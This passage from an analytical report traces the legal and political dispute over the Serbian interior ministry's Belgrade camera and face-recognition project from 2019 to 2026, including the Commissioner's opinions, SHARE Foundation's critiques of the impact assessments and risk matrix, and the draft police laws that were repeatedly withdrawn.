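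On 18 November, SHARE Foundation wrote that the Commissioner's opinion was "confirming the findings" of the three organisations. That describes the overall result fairly, but the Commissioner was not ruling on their paper. The organisations wrote it while the opinion was still in preparation and announced it six days after the date of the opinion. The agreement is still significant because the Commissioner had its own duty to examine the Ministry's document. However, the agreement does not cover every claim in the joint analysis, and Ružić's summary does not indicate that the Commissioner endorsed the criticism of the crime research or the call for a suspension.

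### The revised assessment of April 2020

The Ministry sent the Commissioner a revised assessment in April 2020, during Serbia's pandemic state of emergency. The main account of it is a study by SHARE's staff for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The police would have 8,100 cameras, including fixed cameras on poles, body-worn cameras, cameras on vehicles and mobile terminals connected to the police's wireless network. The total is therefore not comparable with the 1,000 or 2,000 cameras the minister announced in 2019, but it shows that the project had expanded well beyond fixed cameras on poles.

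The Ministry planned to run face detection on everyone who walked through an area covered by the cameras. Detection finds a face in an image without establishing whose it is, and on its own it reveals much less about a person than recognition does. But recognition starts with detection, so a system that detects every face has already isolated the images it would need to identify everyone.

The police would also use the system for "profiling", a term the Ministry did not explain. In data protection law it usually means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour, which could cover anything from detecting loitering to predicting who may commit an offence. The Ministry could pass the data to "authorized recipients", which it defined so broadly that the Commissioner could not tell who they were, whether they needed the data or how they would protect it.

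The Ministry also planned to use face recognition for "general purposes", to protect the life and health of the people recorded or of others. SHARE's staff believe that this wording would allow arbitrary use. But Serbian law calls crime and public security tasks "special purposes", so the Ministry may have meant only tasks outside that category, such as finding a lost person who needs medical help. The general regime recognises vital interests as a ground for processing data for such tasks.

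Even so, the ground would not fit a city-wide system. To find one person whose life was in danger, the software would have to scan thousands of passers-by who were not in danger. The GDPR, on which the general regime is modelled, allows the use of sensitive data on this ground only if the people concerned cannot consent. For police purposes in the narrower sense, a statute remained the only possible basis.

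### The second opinion

The Commissioner again gave a negative opinion. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study, the Commissioner found that the Ministry had still not delivered the required documents about the project and that the authorities had no legal basis for processing biometric data collected through video surveillance of public places.

SHARE's staff do not date the second opinion. Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović, who did their research between mid-July and mid-September 2020, refer to the Commissioner's "opinions" on the camera assessments in the plural, so the second had probably appeared by about then.

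The Ministry could supply the missing documents itself, and it could define profiling or name the recipients in a third version. But it needed parliament to change the law to provide the missing legal basis. The opinion was a formal warning and did not order the Ministry to stop, but it left the Ministry with no credible way to use face recognition under the existing law.

A by-law could not provide the missing legal basis for face recognition. In 2020 the interior minister issued a rulebook on recording in public places, as Article 52 of the Police Law required. According to Petrović, the police must give notice of recording through signs, the Ministry's website or the media, and a camera may not cover more space than its purpose requires. The rulebook applies to fixed cameras, body-worn cameras, phones and other devices. The purposes it lists for recording include identifying offenders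 and missing people, but Petrović mentions no rules on facial templates or databases. The notices address part of the complaint about transparency, but it remained unclear whose biometric data the police could use.

At a public parliamentary hearing in May 2021, the Ministry's representative, Slobodan Nedeljković, said that face recognition was not in use, partly because the Commissioner had found no legal basis for processing biometric data.

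## What followed: cameras, draft laws and a further assessment

The Ministry kept installing cameras after both of the Commissioner's negative opinions. SHARE tracked the installation through its "Thousands of Cameras" initiative, which asked residents to photograph cameras and upload their positions to a public map. By 20 March 2021, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study, the map showed 1,055 cameras at 473 locations in Belgrade, while the Ministry's website listed 243 locations. Some of the difference may be due to other public bodies' cameras, since a passer-by cannot always tell who owns a camera. Even the Ministry's figure was about four times the 61 locations in its first assessment. In 2022 SHARE's director of technology, Andrej Petrovski, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the project had mapped some 2,000 cameras across Serbia, most of them in Belgrade.

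### Whether the police were using face recognition

The map could not show which software the police were running, because they analyse the footage in a data centre. The evidence for 2021 and 2022 is therefore mainly official denials. Nedeljković made one to parliament in May 2021. Commissioner Milan Marinović also said the government had assured him that no face recognition software was in use, as Gomez reported for Euronews in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?* An EU spokesperson, Ana Pisonero, told Euronews that Serbia had put biometric processing on hold until it amended its legislation.

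None of these statements independently confirms the denial. The Commissioner's office had carried out an inspection in 2019, but Marinović now cited only an assurance, and Pisonero was describing the result of talks with the Serbian government. However, the Ministry's critics gave a similar account. SHARE's staff wrote in 2021 that the police seemed to be using the cameras mainly for ordinary surveillance, and RFE/RL reported in 2022 that the recognition feature was inactive. The denial was probably true of the Huawei cameras at the time.

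Suspicion grew during environmental protests in late 2021, when people who appeared to be plainclothes officers filmed crowds with a handheld Huawei terminal. The filming does not show that software identified anyone, though the police could search the footage later.

### The draft law of September 2021

The Ministry proposed a new police law, the draft Law on Internal Affairs, to supply the missing legal basis. According to RFE/RL, the draft would have introduced legal grounds for biometric surveillance and given the authorities wide powers to use it. Marinović criticised these provisions. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* objected that the state would constantly treat citizens as potential criminals, and that nobody had assessed in detail how the surveillance would affect vulnerable groups, journalists and activists.

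Opposition also came from abroad. *Serbia*, a report published by the Italian news agency ANSA on 22 September 2021, quotes Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network to which SHARE belongs, and the French Green MEP Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield. Delbos-Corfield called on the government to immediately withdraw the articles on biometric surveillance.

The next day Interior Minister Aleksandar Vulin announced that the Ministry was withdrawing the whole draft at President Aleksandar Vučić's request. Civic Space Watch's *SERBIA* (2021) reports that Vulin still defended the idea, complaining that "the cameras that made London safe were attacked in Belgrade". SHARE welcomed the withdrawal in *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance*.

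The Ministry then began to consult its critics. SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* lists meetings on 30 September, 29 October and 21 December 2021, the second of which was about how the camera system processed biometric data. The Commissioner's office also took part in the talks. Marinović told RFE/RL that any law had to separate the police database of criminals and missing people from the identity-card and passport records of ordinary citizens. The Ministry had not yet done this, and Marinović said he would not sign off on a law until it did. Parliament can pass a law without the Commissioner's consent, but a second public dispute with him would have been awkward for a government that had just withdrawn one draft.

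### The planned Griffeye purchase

In April 2022, during the talks, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) reported that the Ministry had also tried in 2021 to buy Griffeye Analyze DI Pro, a Swedish program with face recognition, and had intended to start using it immediately. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*, a trade-press summary of BIRN's report, adds that the Ministry had not yet completed a purchase. Marinović believed the Ministry was still trying. He said that no police force in the world would give up such a tool and that using it would be unlawful.

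The manufacturer describes the program as an investigative system for a single user, not as software for a camera network. Europol uses it, and the US government uses it in child abuse investigations. Experts told RFE/RL that it could in theory work with Huawei's equipment. The planned purchase is therefore evidence that the Ministry wanted face recognition for investigations, but weak evidence that it was about to scan faces in the streets. The purchase also raises a somewhat different legal question, because the 2020 opinion concerned biometric data from cameras in public places, whereas an officer could use this program on photographs from a suspect's computer.

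### The 2022 impact assessment

In May 2022 the Ministry drafted another impact assessment, and SHARE Foundation commented on it on 3 June. The Ministry sent out a revised version on 21 November and discussed it with civil society organisations and others on 30 November. SHARE replied on 8 December with a letter, *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022).

The new document dealt specifically with software for processing biometric data in the Ministry's camera system, so it avoided the confusion about scope that had weakened the 2019 assessment. SHARE acknowledged that the Ministry had put considerable resources into the document and had accepted many of SHARE's proposals on technical and organisational safeguards, which the letter does not list. SHARE repeated that it opposed any biometric surveillance in public places.

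Its first objection was that the Ministry had still not shown that processing large amounts of biometric data was necessary and proportionate. SHARE conceded that Article 54 does not formally require a police assessment to cover this, but argued that every other question in the assessment depends on it. It proposed six questions for the Ministry, which asked in substance:

- what purposes the system serves and what problems it should solve;
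- how the processing would achieve each purpose;
- how the Ministry would measure success;
- whether a less intrusive measure would do;
- whether existing measures and procedures would do;
- how the Ministry would stop the use of the data for other purposes.

Answering these questions would have made the Ministry's case testable. If the aim was to find missing children, for example, the Ministry would have had to say how often existing methods fail and how it would know whether face recognition did better.

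SHARE also demanded a court order before each use of the technology. The Ministry's document provided for face recognition only in very restricted situations, and SHARE compared it with covert surveillance and computer searches of data, for which the criminal procedure code already requires a court order. The analogy is good, and a court order would have added a check from outside the police. However, a judge who restricted whom the police look for still could not restrict whose faces the software scans.

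Two further objections concerned the use and copying of data. The Ministry planned to compare faces from the cameras with "existing" records but did not specify which ones, so Marinović's question about the identity-card database remained unanswered. It also allowed staff to copy data to memory cards, discs, USB sticks and external drives, and could not control who copied or published the data after that. SHARE cited a leaked recording of a crash outside the government building as an example.

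### The risk matrix

The Ministry's assessment graded risks on a grid that combined the severity of the harm with its likelihood, each at five levels. SHARE proposed a grid of the same size, in which the score is severity multiplied by likelihood:

| | Likelihood 1 (low) | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 5 (high) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
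| Severity 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Severity 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Severity 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Severity 1 (low) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each score falls into one of five bands, and the band determines what the Ministry has to do. The dispute was about where the bands begin and end.

| Band | Ministry: scores | Ministry: cells | SHARE: scores | SHARE: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
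| Negligible | 1–5 | 10 | 1–3 | 5 |
| Tolerable | 6–10 | 7 | 4–6 | 7 |
| Moderate | 11–15 | 4 | 7–11 | 5 |
| Substantial | 16 | 1 | 12–15 | 4 |
| Unacceptable | 20–25 | 3 | 16–25 | 4 |

For the Ministry's version, SHARE's letter gives only the number of cells in each band. The score ranges in the table are inferred, and they produce those numbers if the Ministry also multiplied severity by likelihood. The letter's comparison reverses the labels "tolerable" and "moderate" used in SHARE's legend, so the table follows the legend. On these ranges, SHARE's version would move 15 of the 25 cells up one band and none down.

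The theft of every stored facial template, if rated as harmful as possible (severity 5) but very unlikely (likelihood 1), would score 5, which is negligible in the Ministry's version and tolerable in SHARE's. SHARE's version therefore keeps grave but improbable harms out of the lowest band, as SHARE intended. But its legend requires only monitoring for a tolerable risk, although SHARE insists in its letter that such harms need extremely serious attention. Rating every risk of the highest severity as at least moderate would have served SHARE's purpose better.

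SHARE's more important objection to the ratings concerned two risks, the indiscriminate use of face recognition and the profiling of people. The Ministry had rated both as unacceptable, then lowered them to "substantial" because of its technical and organisational measures. SHARE agreed with the first ratings but replied that nobody can manage an unacceptable risk or reduce it with such measures.

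This goes too far as a general rule, because a high initial rating can reasonably fall if the measures are good enough. SHARE's complaint that these particular measures were too general is stronger. Its examples were background checks on recruits and continuous training for officers, and neither would prevent indiscriminate use if the system itself scans every passer-by.

The Ministry's own grid supports SHARE on this point. Only one of its cells counted as substantial. If the Ministry multiplied severity by likelihood, as SHARE did, that cell was 4 times 4, or 16, and both risks would have remained fairly serious and fairly likely even after the safeguards. A score of 16 is still unacceptable on SHARE's scale, which means the processing should not take place.

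### The draft laws of December 2022

In the same month as SHARE's letter, the Ministry published a second draft Law on Internal Affairs and a draft law on data processing and records. Article 44 of the first draft described a system of fixed and mobile cameras with analytical software, parts of which would process biometric data. Amnesty International (2023) warned that it would allow remote identification in public places and give state authorities access to other parties' video feeds, including those of private operators. With that access, the police could have used far more cameras than they owned.

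SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* describes two kinds of search. An "automated" search would look for faces in real time, limited to places or people the police had specified in "security profiles". A "semi-automated" search would go through earlier data, either to identify someone by comparing the data with other Ministry databases or to trace the movements of a person the police had already identified. The draft laws named both kinds, but only the working draft of the impact assessment explained the difference. This was a serious flaw, because the Ministry could rewrite an assessment without going back to parliament.

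The proposals set a clear limit of 72 hours on storing face images with biometric features, which the system would keep separately from the video, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*. But software can extract a face again from stored video, so the limit would have protected people only if the law also restricted later searches of the recordings.

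SHARE and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy opposed the draft law. Bojan Elek, a researcher at the centre, called it a reworking of the 2021 text and said it would create a police force suited to the ruling party. The Professional Association of the Police supported the proposal and warned against giving it political connotations.

The government abandoned the draft during the public discussion, which was due to end on 31 December. Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) notes that this was the second withdrawal in 16 months. SHARE Foundation quoted the official explanation, which was that the public needed to have its doubts cleared up and understand the law's intention. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation*, Martinović, a lawyer at SHARE, attributed the campaign's success partly to persistence, support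 from EDRi and the debate on the EU's AI Act under way at the time.

The 2022 assessment lost much of its purpose when the draft laws it was meant to accompany were withdrawn. The Commissioner does not appear to have published an opinion on it.

### Reports of face recognition since 2024

Cameras continued to spread without a new law, and bodies other than the Ministry were buying them. In 2024 BIRN found that dozens of schools, kindergartens, markets and public companies had bought systems capable of face recognition, often without any impact assessment, according to a 2026 article in the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*. A new investigation by BIRN and four local outlets, republished by the journalists' association NUNS, found that 200 city buses in Novi Sad send their recordings to software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles. These bodies were subject to the same Data Protection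 Law as the Ministry but were not bound by the Commissioner's opinions on the Belgrade project.

The most direct challenge to the Ministry's denials came in June 2026. The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), a machine-translated article based on BIRN's reporting, cites an anonymous source in the Ministry who said it had bought and installed two face recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from the Russian company NtechLab, and that both were operational. Neither the Ministry nor either company responded to requests for comment.

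Some evidence supports this account. The Ministry's procurement plan for 2019 mentioned an NEC face recognition system, though no tender followed. That year the technology non-profit Qurium found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in 2020 a co-founder of NtechLab said the company had clients in Serbia. These facts make a purchase plausible but do not show that the police connected either program to the Belgrade cameras. The 2021 denial could also have been true when Nedeljković made it. By mid-2026, however, it was no longer safe to assume that the police had no working face recognition.

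In November 2024, the concrete roof of a railway station in Novi Sad collapsed, killing 16 people, and the mass protests that followed made the question more urgent. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Serbia 2025* reports unlawful surveillance of protesters, journalists and civil society organisations. SHARE has confirmed that spyware targeted at least 14 people in 2026, including members of the student movement. Evidence of face recognition at the protests is much weaker. Despite its headline, The Geopost's article gives no example of Serbian police identifying a protester with either program, and its examples of use against dissidents are from Russia and Iran.

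### The draft laws of 2026

In spring 2026 the Ministry opened public consultations on new drafts of the Law on Internal Affairs and the law on its data processing. This time it left out the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy had coordinated talks with the Ministry on the previous text in the first half of 2023. In its comments of 20 April, the Centre welcomed both the omission and the clearer separation between the purposes of processing and between categories of people, which Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović had found missing from the existing records.

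The centre still found serious faults in the draft on data processing. Three articles set a minimum period for keeping data where data protection law requires a maximum. The draft did not define the term "passivisation", and it only listed the measures for protecting data, leaving the details to a by-law from the minister. These faults matter even without face recognition, because the police can later search footage they have kept for years.

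The government planned to adopt the package by the end of June. In July parliament passed a weapons law from the same round of consultations, *Politika* reported, but it does not appear to have passed the two internal affairs laws. On 24 August its internal affairs committee was considering other bills from the Ministry, including changes to the DNA register, according to the National Assembly of Serbia's *30th Sitting of the Defence and Internal Affairs Committee* (2026). On 23 November a newly elected parliament was still in its first sitting. The Police Law and the Records Law, which the Commissioner had found insufficient in 2020, therefore apparently still governed the cameras.

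The Ministry of Justice had meanwhile published a draft of a new data protection law on 30 July, with a consultation until 10 September. In *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, the lawyer Petar Mijatovic writes that the draft expands the law from 102 to 175 articles and moves police processing into a separate part, which should end much of the confusion about which rules bind the police. The draft also introduces the rules on video surveillance that the ministry had declined to include in 2018. They cover public areas and limit the storage of footage to six months. The general rules would apply to the police only secondarily, so whether the six-month limit would bind them depends on their separate part of the law.

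The draft would require an impact assessment and the Commissioner's opinion for high-risk AI systems. This would put into statute a duty that the Ministry already had in 2019 under the Commissioner's list.
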